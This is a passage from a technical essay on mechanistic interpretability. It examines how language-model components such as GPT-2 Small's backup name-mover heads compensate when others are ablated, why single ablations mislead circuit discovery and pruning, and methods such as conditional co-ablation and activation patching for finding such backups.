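The exception with a sum near zero is a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral. Its fitted contribution is 0.002 in the intact run, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.188 at dose −1, which is how a gradual backup would behave. But these values are averages over true and false statements, so contributions of opposite sign could be cancelling in the intact run.

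In Llama, at least six of the 18 negative-slope directions had no reliable effect in the intact run. They began to support the verdict as the dose fell, but none contributed more than about 0.01 logits at a dose of −1. Two other Llama neurons oppose the verdict in the instruction-tuned model but are only weakly active in the pretrained model it came from. They respond to the swap in both versions, which suggests that a component can respond this way without first clearly opposing the verdict.

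Ahmad and colleagues also offer evidence from the weights that the connection exists before any ablation. They compared the direction the primary neuron writes in with the directions each downstream component reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison measures the strength of a connection but not its sign.

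This supports their view that compensation comes from a fixed property of the network, but we would expect the same under preemption. An ablation doesn't change the weights, so a backup must also be connected to the primary component already. Likewise, assassin B was ready to respond to A's behaviour before anyone removed A. The two accounts differ on what the component contributes in the intact run, and a connection in the weights doesn't show which is right.

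### Seven heads in the indirect object circuit

The claim about the best-known backups is based on a second experiment, in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped, and applied doses to the two name movers in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten heads of the published circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the linear law, all with negative slopes.

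| Head | Role in earlier work | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved response |
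| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No, slope near zero |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No, slope near zero |

Only one of the seven heads, L10H7, is a known suppressor. Five are documented backups, and the last, L10H0, is one of the three name movers that supply the answer in the intact run. "Counterweight" is the wrong word for this group, most clearly for L10H0, which supports "Mary" from the start. Its negative slope means that it supports her name more when the other two name movers weaken.

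The table gives slopes but not the values of $\text{own}_r$, so it doesn't show what the five backups contributed in the intact run. But Gong and colleagues' measurements show that the eight backups together already supported the right name before any ablation, so at least some of them weren't counterweights.

The slopes do show that the response was unevenly distributed. Between the intact run and dose 0, L10H7's contribution rose by 0.89, while the five backups together added 0.31. In the deletion experiment by Gong and colleagues, the backups' contribution grew by 1.11. These figures aren't on the same scale, because one experiment applied doses to two name movers while the other deleted all three, and the two measured a head's contribution differently. But the relative importance of release and takeover seems to depend on how the experimenter weakens the name movers.

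L11H10's response was curved because this head reads the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, which was changing at the same time. When Ahmad and colleagues included L10H7 among the heads they controlled, L11H10's response became almost straight and nearly four times as steep. This fits the earlier finding that the two copy suppressors compensate for each other.

The count of seven depends on the method of analysis. When the researchers computed the reference values as they had for the true-or-false task, all ten heads passed the test for a reliable slope. When they left the intact run out of the fit, two reachable heads no longer passed, and one head that the intervention couldn't reach did. L10H7's slope is large enough to remain clearly reliable, but the smallest slopes may not be.

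### The case for dormant backups

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a group of heads, separate from the negative heads, in the before-and-after measurements by McDougall and colleagues. These heads had no large negative effect in the intact run but contributed to the right answer once the name movers were removed. A release of opposition can't explain this change, because they had little opposition to release.

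Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup is possible in principle and that measurements of the intact model can miss it. For example, suppose a primary component has activation $s$, which is 1 in the intact run, and two other components also have activation 1. The first of these contributes $(1-s)$ times its activation to the output, and the second never contributes anything. In the intact run, ablating either of these two or slightly changing its activation has no effect on the output. When the experimenter sets $s$ to 0, the first contributes 1 and the second still contributes 0. This shows why such a backup would be hard to find, but it doesn't show that real models contain one.

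The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are not completely silent before the ablation. They contribute 0.57 in total. The average per head is about 0.07, less than 3 percent of the gap between the names, and it rises to 0.21 after the ablation. Calling the heads "dormant" exaggerates the change, but it fits the measurements better than "opposing".

L10H6's contribution tripled in the deletion experiment, but its slope under the dose method was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference may help explain how these heads work. The third name mover, L10H0, can't have caused it, because L10H0 is in the same layer as L10H6 and has no influence on it. Both results must therefore come from what the experimenters did to L9H6 and L9H9.

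The dose method changes only what differs between the two sentences. In this task, a name mover copies a name in both, so any signal that some name has been copied stays the same at every dose. Deleting the head removes that signal too. McDougall and colleagues found that most backups respond mainly to a part of the name movers' output other than the prediction of "Mary". If that part is the same for both names, the dose method will not activate the backups.

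This explanation is untested, but the limitation isn't in doubt. Ahmad and colleagues state that they don't measure signals common to both prompts. They also accept that their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which a component with almost no connection to the primary one in the intact run becomes active only after an ablation. Their method is well suited to finding counterweights, which respond to the content of the answer, but is likely to miss backups that respond to its absence.

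### Layers that oppose each other in ordinary runs

The counterweight account has some independent support. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers opposed each other during ordinary runs in five of seven model families.

Models learn this opposition during training. Published checkpoints of OLMo 7B show no consistent sign of it after 5 percent of training. By 21 percent it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. The opposition also varies with the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers clearly opposed each other at each token. The average was 12.4 pairs for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability", and it rose by about one pair for every thousand tokens of preceding text.

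They suggest that one layer produces several possible readings of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce the readings "hundreds", "thousands" and "millions", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this idea.

If a later layer routinely cancels part of an earlier layer's output, deleting the earlier layer also stops the cancelling. Ablations in these models should therefore often remove some opposition from later layers. The experiment doesn't show how much this affects the correct token's logit.

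Some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the direction of their predecessor's output after the experimenter removed that output. Simple cancelling can't explain this. Like a positive value of $\text{own}_r$, this behavior requires information from another source, and Patrawala and colleagues allow that it may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the ordinary cancelling.

Neither Microsoft's Phi models nor GPT-2 show such opposition, even though GPT-2 has copy-suppression heads. Averages over whole layers can therefore miss opposition between individual heads.

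### Which cases are preemption

The two conditions for preemption concern what a component contributes before and after the primary signal is lost, so it doesn't matter whether that contribution changes gradually or abruptly. For example, Assassin B would still be a preempted cause if he lowered his gun slowly.

| Component | Intact run | Primary signal gone | Preempted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 | Oppose the right name | Oppose it less | No |
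| Late MLP blocks in McGrath and colleagues' model | Suppress the answer | Suppress it less | No |
| Most of the strongly responding neurons in the true-or-false task | Oppose the right verdict | Oppose it less | No |
| Name mover L10H0, when only the layer 9 name movers weaken | Supports the right name strongly | Supports it slightly more | No |
| Backup name movers in GPT-2 Small | Small support each, 0.57 together | 1.68 together | Largely |
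| Attention layer 20, after the ablation of layer 18 | Unresolved for individual heads | Supports the answer more | Undecided |

The backup name movers are the best documented case of preemption in a language model, but they fit the definition only partly. Each head alone contributes little in the intact run and more after the ablation, as the definition requires. Together, however, the heads already supply about a third of what they supply after the ablation, so they are partly preempted and partly an active second cause. Mueller's classification of these heads as preempted is therefore reasonable, but his extension of it to the whole Hydra effect isn't, because much of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured came from MLP blocks that had been suppressing the answer.

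Attention layer 20 might be a second case. Measuring its heads separately, first with layer 18 intact and then while scaling down layer 18's whole output in steps, would show which heads initially had an effect near zero and which had an effect in the opposite direction.

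## Wrong conclusions from removing one component at a time

Whether a later component takes over or merely stops opposing the answer, removing the earlier one costs less than it would if nothing had responded. An invented example shows most of the mistakes that can follow. A model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one by 3.0 logits. Component A supports the correct answer. Component B, further downstream, contributes nothing unless A's signal is missing. An experimenter runs the model four times:

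| Run | Lead of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | |
| Without A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Without B | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Without both | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Removing A alone lowers the output by 0.3 logits and removing B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 2.1. B supplies the other 1.8 logits once A is gone, and neither single ablation reveals this. Because B does nothing in the intact run, removing it is equivalent to freezing it at its value in that run. So if no other component responds to the loss of A, A's direct effect is 2.1 logits.

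In the indirect object task, the three name movers correspond to A and the eight backups to B. Removing only the name movers does little damage. When Gong and colleagues removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. The ratio is 7 in the invented example, so the example exaggerates a real pattern.

### Components ranked too low

A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 0.5 logits would discard A. They could catch the mistake by noticing that A's direct effect is seven times its total effect. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for automated searches that choose components by total effect. They add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking by total effect would be least reliable for the most important components.

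Compensation can even give a component's measured effect the wrong sign. If B supplied 2.4 logits instead of 1.8, the lead without A would be 3.3, and A would seem to harm the answer. Rushing and Nanda observed this overcompensation on some tokens, where removing a head that had supported the correct token improved the model's prediction.

B is harder to find because the loss from removing it alone is exactly zero, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. Other measurements of the intact model don't help either. Gong and colleagues proved that a silent backup can look like an irrelevant component in activations and gradients as well as in single ablations. In their test on the known backup heads, the best attribution score based on the intact model reached 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. B can be identified because the loss from removing it rises from 0 to 1.8 once A is gone, but a list of single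 ablations doesn't include that second number.

### Circuits that work but leave out the backup

Many circuit searches prune step by step, testing a connection, deleting it if the output hardly changes, and then testing the next one in the model that remains. With a threshold of 0.5 logits, the circuit such a search would find in the invented model depends on the order of testing. If it tests B first, it deletes B because the output doesn't change, then keeps A because removing A now changes the output by 2.1 logits. If it tests A first, it deletes A because the output changes by only 0.3, then keeps B because removing B now changes the output by 1.8. In the second circuit, the backup looks like the mechanism, although B did nothing in the intact run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, name incompleteness as a reason searches return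 different circuits on different runs.

Both circuits would pass the usual test, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average lead for the correct answer, and $F(C)$ the lead when the experimenter removes everything outside circuit $C$. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The circuit with everything except B has a lead of 3.0, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful.

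Completeness is a stricter requirement. The circuit and the full model must still agree after the experimenter removes the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ contains only A, the circuit's lead falls to 0.9 while the full model's falls only to 2.7. The difference is 1.8, exactly the amount that the single ablations missed.

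Wang and colleagues also require that a circuit contain no unnecessary components, which they call minimality. A component passes if it makes a clear difference after some other set of components is removed, even if its effect in the intact run is small. B passes because it makes such a difference once A is gone.

"Interpretability in the Wild" shows that faithfulness can be misleading. Its 26-head circuit for the indirect object task fell 0.46 short of the full model's lead of 3.56, while a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers fell only 0.1 short. Leaving out both groups may have helped, since the backup heads raise the right name's score and the negative heads lower it. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, or random sets, the full model kept much more of its lead than the simpler circuit did. The 26-head circuit did better in these tests, but it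 also failed when they searched for damaging subsets.

Chen and colleagues use logic gates to explain the problem. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce an effect. A circuit can then be faithful with only one of them, so a search that also favours small circuits is biased towards dropping the other.

Some later papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, test completeness differently. They remove the whole circuit from the full model and check that the behaviour breaks down. If the proposed circuit contains A but not B, removing the circuit leaves a lead of 2.7, which exposes the omission. This takes one ablation instead of a search through every subset. But Chen and colleagues also show that a circuit can pass this test with only one of two necessary components, because removing either one breaks the behaviour. A claim that a circuit is "complete" is therefore hard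 to judge without knowing which definition the researchers used.

### Knockouts that seem to refute a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher has reason to think that A produces the answer. She removes A, sees that the correct answer still leads by 2.7, and gives up the hypothesis. But her experiment shows only that the model can answer without A, which doesn't settle whether the model uses A when A is present.

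Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task after they ablated its name mover heads. They already knew what those heads did in the intact model, so they looked for other heads that had taken over. If they had started with the ablation, they could easily have concluded that the name movers didn't matter.

The contributions of downstream components help to interpret a failed knockout. If A had played no part, removing it should leave those contributions roughly unchanged. In the example, B's contribution rises by 1.8, nearly as much as A's direct effect. This shows that something responded to A's loss, but not that B took over from A, since Ahmad and colleagues would expect the same rise from a counterweight.

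### Components that are safe to prune only one at a time

An engineer who wants a smaller model might remove each component on its own, measure the loss, and delete the components with the smallest losses. Removing A alone loses 0.3 logits and removing B alone loses none, so both look safe to delete, but deleting both loses 2.1 of the 3.0 logits. The warning sign is a joint loss well above the sum of the single losses.

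Wang and colleagues found something similar in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. When they removed any single block after the first, the model still did the indirect object task well. When they removed all eleven, it couldn't do the task at all. This alone doesn't prove that the blocks compensate for one another, because eleven modest losses could also add up to failure.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports a larger discrepancy in four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Ye selected components that had large gradients but small effects when ablated singly. Removing one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. The results varied widely across ten training runs. In one run, the single ablations did not reduce accuracy on average, but the joint ablation cut it from 73 percent to zero. In another,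 the single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation by 14.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict. That figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss, but it should be compared with the sum of the single losses. For two components, the sum would be 6.2 points and the joint loss about 7 times as large. For four, the sum would be 12.4 points and the joint loss about 3.5 times as large.

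Ye also chose components partly because they had little effect when removed alone, which makes the gap look larger. And he counted a sequence as correct only if every number was in the right place. A yes-or-no measure can hide small losses until several combine. The experiment is good evidence that single ablations don't reliably predict the effect of joint pruning, but it doesn't show that any component took over from another.

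*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from removing any set of components equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. A and B have one such term, which equals 1.8. Ten components have 1,013, and single ablations measure none of them.

Interactions between components can also make the loss from removing them together smaller. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with their outputs on a sentence with unrelated names. The gap between the model's scores for the two original names shrank by 3.68. It shrank by more when they replaced only the 26 heads of the published circuit. So once those 26 heads were replaced, replacing the other 118 moved the model back towards the right answer.

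### When the direct effect overstates a component

These errors might suggest ranking components by direct effect instead, but that fails when a later component erases part of the output. Take Rushing and Nanda's case of a later component, N, that subtracts 70 percent of what an earlier one, P, adds. With invented numbers, where P adds 1.0 logits and the intact lead is again 3.0, the four runs are:

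| Run | Lead of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | |
| Without P | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Without N | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Without both | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Removing P lowers the lead by 0.3, just as removing A did. But here 0.3 is a fair measure of what P adds to the final answer in the intact run, and P's direct effect of 1.0 overstates it more than threefold. Ablating the later component distinguishes the two cases, because removing N raises the lead while removing B left it unchanged.

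McGrath and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the MLP blocks that suppressed answers in their model. If later blocks routinely undo part of a layer's output, that layer's direct effect on the logits is not enough to describe its role. A large gap between direct and total effect is therefore evidence that something responded to the ablation, but the experimenter can't determine from the gap which of the two numbers to trust.

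### When a single ablation is the right test

The total effect is the right measure of what happens when an engineer deletes A and nothing else, because she loses only 0.3 logits. Mueller makes a similar exception for editing and pruning, where it may be enough to know which components affect the output. But each measurement applies only to the model she measured, so after deleting A she has to measure B again.

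Rushing and Nanda defend removing one component at a time, and their argument also applies to circuit analysis. A researcher looking for a circuit only needs to know which components are important, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Compensation is also usually partial, so an automated search would still have some signal, as McGrath and colleagues point out. If three components have direct effects of 10, 1 and 0.1 logits and the model restores 70 percent of each, their total effects are 3, 0.3 and 0.03, which leaves the ranking unchanged and the gaps large.

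The argument is weaker when compensation differs between components. A component with a direct effect of 1.0 logits and 90 percent compensation has a total effect of 0.1, so it ranks below an uncompensated component with a direct effect of 0.3. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline cases may end up on the wrong side of the threshold. They also warn that compensation may be complete, or more than complete, on certain narrow sets of prompts. Circuit studies often use such prompts.

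Partial compensation also helps the experimenter find only A, because removing B from the intact model has no effect whether compensation is partial or full. The defence therefore works for researchers who want to know what the intact model relies on, but not for those who want to know which components would take over after a removal.

### Mueller's two objections

Mueller argues that single ablations miss important causes. One objection he considers is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that models may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. The missed components would then not be a random sample, and researchers would get a distorted picture of what models do.

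Mueller gives no example, but an observation by Rushing and Nanda would fit. They report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, whereas name movers are. If so, single ablations in the indirect object task would tend to reveal heads that help detect the repeated name and miss those that supply the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain the whole mechanism, but less so for someone who needs only one component that changes the output. How serious it is overall depends on how unevenly compensation is distributed, which Mueller doesn't estimate.

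The second objection is that Mueller's examples treat causes as all-or-nothing, while effects in a neural network come in degrees, so a partial cause should have a small effect rather than none. Mueller replies that graded effects aren't always transitive either, and that groups of redundant components remain hard to find by intervening on one component at a time. Researchers also usually apply a threshold, which turns graded effects into a yes-or-no classification.

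The objection is right that a graded measurement records 0.3 for A and that researchers can avoid the threshold problem by reporting every effect, but B's graded effect is still exactly zero. Single ablations are enough only if effects are also additive, meaning that removing one component doesn't change the effect of removing another. That usually holds for components active at the same time, as Mueller concedes, but not for an inactive backup.

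Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a related form of additivity by swapping each attention head's output between a normal prompt and an altered one, in both directions. If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, both directions would give the same result. In GPT-2 Small, the two resulting rankings of heads had a rank correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the prompts differed by one word. On the indirect object task with unrelated names in the altered prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was as low as 0.15. The importance of many heads depended on what the rest of the model was doing, even though all these effects were continuous.

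The near-perfect agreement on the grammar task doesn't rule out backups there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interactions shrink as the two prompts become more alike, so the difference between the prompts may have been too small to activate any backups. Some benchmarks for circuit discovery have a similar weakness. They use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model was negligible throughout. A search method can do well on such models without having to find a backup.

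## How to find components that matter only after a removal

In the four-run example, component B affects the output only after A is removed, so an experimenter looking for B must already suspect A. Mueller still expects preemption to be easier to uncover than overdetermination. An experimenter can ablate the components already found and see which others start to affect the output, whereas overdetermination offers no obvious place to start. The search below builds on that idea and adds checks for counterweights and for chance.

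### The search in five steps

1. Measure the direct and total effects of every component with the final normalisation held fixed, and flag those whose direct effect is much larger than their total effect. A's effects are 2.1 and 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, the three name movers contribute 2.52 to the gap between the names, but the losses from removing each one alone add up to only 0.30.
2. Ablate the flagged components together and save the resulting logits as a new baseline.
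3. Keep the flagged set ablated and ablate every other component in turn. The components whose effects have grown most since step 1 are the candidates. B's effect rises from 0 to 1.8.
4. With the flagged set still ablated, hold the candidates at their outputs from the intact run. If they carry the repair, the answer gets worse. Check the sign of their intact contributions too, because a counterweight starts out negative.
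5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with control sets that do similar damage at a similar depth. If the same candidates appear, they respond to damage in general and aren't backups for the flagged components.

Steps 3 and 4 measure different things. Ablating a candidate removes everything it contributes, including what it contributed before the first removal, while freezing it removes only its response to that removal. In Gong and colleagues' indirect object experiment, ablating the eight backups after the name movers caused a further loss of 1.02 logits, and freezing them instead caused a further loss of 0.57.

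The first step would miss some compensated components, such as head S from the earlier example, whose direct and total effects on the answer are both zero. To find such a head, an experimenter would have to measure its effect on the head it steers.

The table shows how many evaluations each step takes for $n$ components, $k$ of which are flagged. One evaluation means running the model on the whole set of prompts.

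| Step | Evaluations | GPT-2 Small, 144 heads, 3 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct and total effects | $n + 1$ | 145 |
| 2. Ablate the flagged set | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Re-measure the others | $n - k$ | 141 |
| 4. Freeze the candidates | 1 per group of candidates | 1 |
| 5. Controls | $n - k + 2$ per control set | 143 |

Finding well-matched control sets takes extra time, because the experimenter has to try many sets to find a few that match. The rest is quick. Gong and colleagues report that scanning all heads before and after a removal, with 48 prompts on one GPU, took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

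Testing every combination would avoid having to choose a flagged set, but the number of combinations grows too fast with group size. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small would take about three and a half minutes. But the name movers and their backups form a group of eleven, and testing all of the more than $9 \times 10^{15}$ groups of that size would take about six million years. In Llama 3.1 8B, testing even the groups of three would take about a year. Mueller considers an exhaustive search intractable even with fast gradient-based approximations.

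### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed steps 2 and 3 into a scoring method called conditional co-ablation. It compares a component's ablation effect in the intact model with its effect after the removal of a chosen primary set $S$. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits with the set $M$ ablated. The two effects of component $u$ are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

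and its score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}(v)$ takes in the whole vocabulary. If the intact model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the ablation changes its logit by $v_i$, then

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by how likely the intact model considered each token. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

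Suppose the model in the four-run example has only two possible answers. A lead of 3.0 logits gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.95, and the variance is 0.045 times the squared change in the lead. B's effect therefore grows from 0 to $0.045 \times 1.8^2$, or about 0.15.

Squaring matters when the later component offsets the earlier one. In the other four-run example, component N cancels 70 percent of what P adds. Removing N raises the lead by 0.7 in the intact model and changes nothing once P is gone. Written as losses, these effects are −0.7 and 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives an increase of 0.7, so an experimenter who did this would mistake N for a backup. Under Gong and colleagues' score, N's effect shrinks from about 0.02 to 0, so N ranks below a component that never has any effect.

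But squaring also discards the direction of the effect. A component that harms the answer more after the removal would score as highly as one that restores it, so the freezing test in step 4 is still necessary.

#### Why a record of the intact run isn't enough

Gong and colleagues' proof uses the earlier example, in which a dormant backup's output counts only in proportion to $1 - s$, where $s$ is the primary component's signal. In the intact run $s$ is 1, so the backup has the same activation, ablation effect and gradient as an irrelevant component.

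Any score computed from these three measurements must give the two components the same value, however clever the formula.

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. It doesn't rule out methods that measure how components behave in relation to each other, and such methods do well on the real backups.

#### Growth as a sum of interactions

For two components, growth in the ordinary loss equals the interaction term from the previous section, which is 1.8 for A and B.

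When the primary set has three heads, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of seven interaction terms, one for each way of combining the candidate with one, two or all three of those heads. Two scans measure this sum but not the individual terms. The terms can have opposite signs, so a candidate whose effect doesn't grow may still have interactions that cancel. Gong and colleagues also tried adding up only the pairwise terms, but this took 567 evaluations instead of 283 and identified backups slightly less well.

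### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect object task, where removing the three name movers reduces the 2.57-logit gap by 0.28. They ranked the other 141 heads by growth and used ROC-AUC to measure how high the eight documented backups ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

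| Ranking of heads | Name movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (difference) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect (ratio) | Both | 0.984 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | No | 0.93 |

The third and fourth rows show why step 3 compares two measurements. Some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present, and the subtraction removes them from the top of the list. A ratio works even better here, but it becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero, as it is for a fully silent backup.

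The preprint's figures differ between versions. One abstract gives 0.815 for the best score based on the intact model. The full text, which is the better one to cite, gives 0.665 and breaks it down by prompt sample.

Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads and six of the top 20 are documented backups. Some of the others may be undocumented backups, which is one reason to freeze candidates before drawing conclusions about them. Freezing the top eight caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random groups of eight, although the random results varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.37).

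The correlation in the last row is consistent with the proof because it compares each head with the name movers instead of looking at that head alone. An experimenter could have used it to find most of these backups without removing anything. The same is true of a simpler measurement, each head's attention to the right name in the intact run, which reached 0.96. However, the attention measurement requires knowing what a name mover does, and the correlation can't establish that a head takes over when the name movers fail.

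#### Was the test circular?

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers and seeing which heads responded, so it would be unsurprising if another method that ablates the name movers found the same heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. They picked heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy it, then separated the three with the largest direct contributions from five with small ones. The first group was the three known name movers, and three of the other five were documented backups. Growth identified the five with a score of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

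The test could also have been too easy because all the documented backups are in layers 9 to 11. Restricting the ranking to those layers lowered the score only to 0.909.

#### Controls for damage

The method would be much less useful if any sufficiently damaging ablation produced the same ranking. To check this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the answer, change in the output distribution and average depth. On two fresh samples of prompts, these sets scored 0.397 and 0.405 on average, while the name movers scored 0.944 and 0.934. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

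Removing the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, gave an intermediate score of 0.688. This makes sense if disturbing the name movers' inputs also activates some of their backups.

They also scaled down the name movers' outputs a quarter at a time. The average loss from ablating one backup was 0.047 logits with the name movers intact, and rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with each further reduction. The backup effect looks gradual, though an average could hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. Unlike the dose test of Ahmad and colleagues, this scaling weakens everything the name movers write, including any signal common to both names.

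#### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs someone to supply the primary set. Gong and colleagues took theirs from earlier research and regard finding it automatically as a separate problem. Step 1 is a reasonable way to propose a primary set, but nobody has yet shown that it works for an unfamiliar behaviour.

Leaving out part of the primary set does little harm, but adding unrelated heads does more. The score was 0.97 with two of the three name movers and 0.94 with only one. One extra head reduced the score to 0.92, and four reduced it to 0.74. An experimenter who isn't sure about a component should probably leave it out of the first search and add it later. Each new primary set requires repeating only steps 2 and 3, because the experimenter can reuse the single-ablation results.

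#### Completing the circuit

Finding backups should also make a circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues measured how much the gap between the names fell when they removed the name movers, first in the full model and then in a circuit that lacked the backups. The two losses differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads with the most growth reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. (The abstract that differs from the full text reports a reduction from 0.75 to 0.21.)

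This test is less convincing than the ranking, because a circuit can evidently match the full model's loss without containing the right heads. Choosing heads only for their large effect after the removal brought the difference down further, to 0.18, even though that method is poor at finding backups.

In a second test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads they had selected, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The gap between the names differed by 0.99 logits on average. They describe this as a close match, although the difference for random heads was only 1.24. The match was better for the overall output distribution, where the divergence was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random heads.

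### Other tasks and models

Documented backups exist only for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, so tests elsewhere need another standard. For each candidate, Gong and colleagues ablated a primary set, froze the candidate at its output from the intact model, and took the extra loss as the amount of repair it provided. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three forms of prompt for each.

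Growth and repair had a positive rank correlation in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average was 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for duplicate-token heads. Even in its best case, growth is a weak guide to how much repair each head provides. This may be because growth reflects changes across the whole vocabulary, while repair in the name tasks concerns only the gap between two names. For every documented backup, less than 1 percent of the measured effect lay along that gap.

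The other test covered eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including Pythia, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, the researchers took four induction heads as the primary set and used growth to choose ten more heads. They then removed all fourteen and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated sequences of random tokens. Depending on the model, the drop in performance was 1.9 to 22 times as large as when the ten additional heads were chosen at random.

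This is weaker evidence for backups than it seems, because the loss includes everything the ten heads contributed in the intact model. Heads that were important all along therefore count as much as heads that became important. Choosing the ten by single ablation gave a larger loss in three of the eight models, and the best gradient-based method did slightly better than growth on average. The experiment shows that the method picks heads that matter for repeated sequences in many models, but not whether those heads were dormant.

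### Restoring components instead of removing them

Another approach to redundancy starts from a run in which the behaviour is missing and tries to restore it. It uses activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. For example, the "clean" run might use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome", and the "corrupted" run "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching in both directions.

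Noising, a kind of resample ablation, tests whether a component is necessary by copying its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether restoring the component is sufficient by copying its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns.

Noising and denoising can give very different results. If an output needs both of two components (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), noising one has no effect because the other remains, while denoising either one restores the output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which might lead a reader to expect denoising to find them.

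That works for overdetermination but can fail for preemption. Let $X$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output be $\max(A_1, A_2)$. With overdetermination, both components simply follow the prompt:

$$A_1 = X, \qquad A_2 = X.$$

With preemption, the backup also needs the primary component to be inactive:

$$A_1 = X, \qquad A_2 = X\,(1 - A_1).$$

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
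|---|---|---|
| Noise $A_1$ in the clean run | No change | No change |
| Noise $A_2$ in the clean run | No change | No change |
| Denoise $A_1$ in the corrupted run | Output returns | Output returns |
| Denoise $A_2$ in the corrupted run | Output returns | No change |

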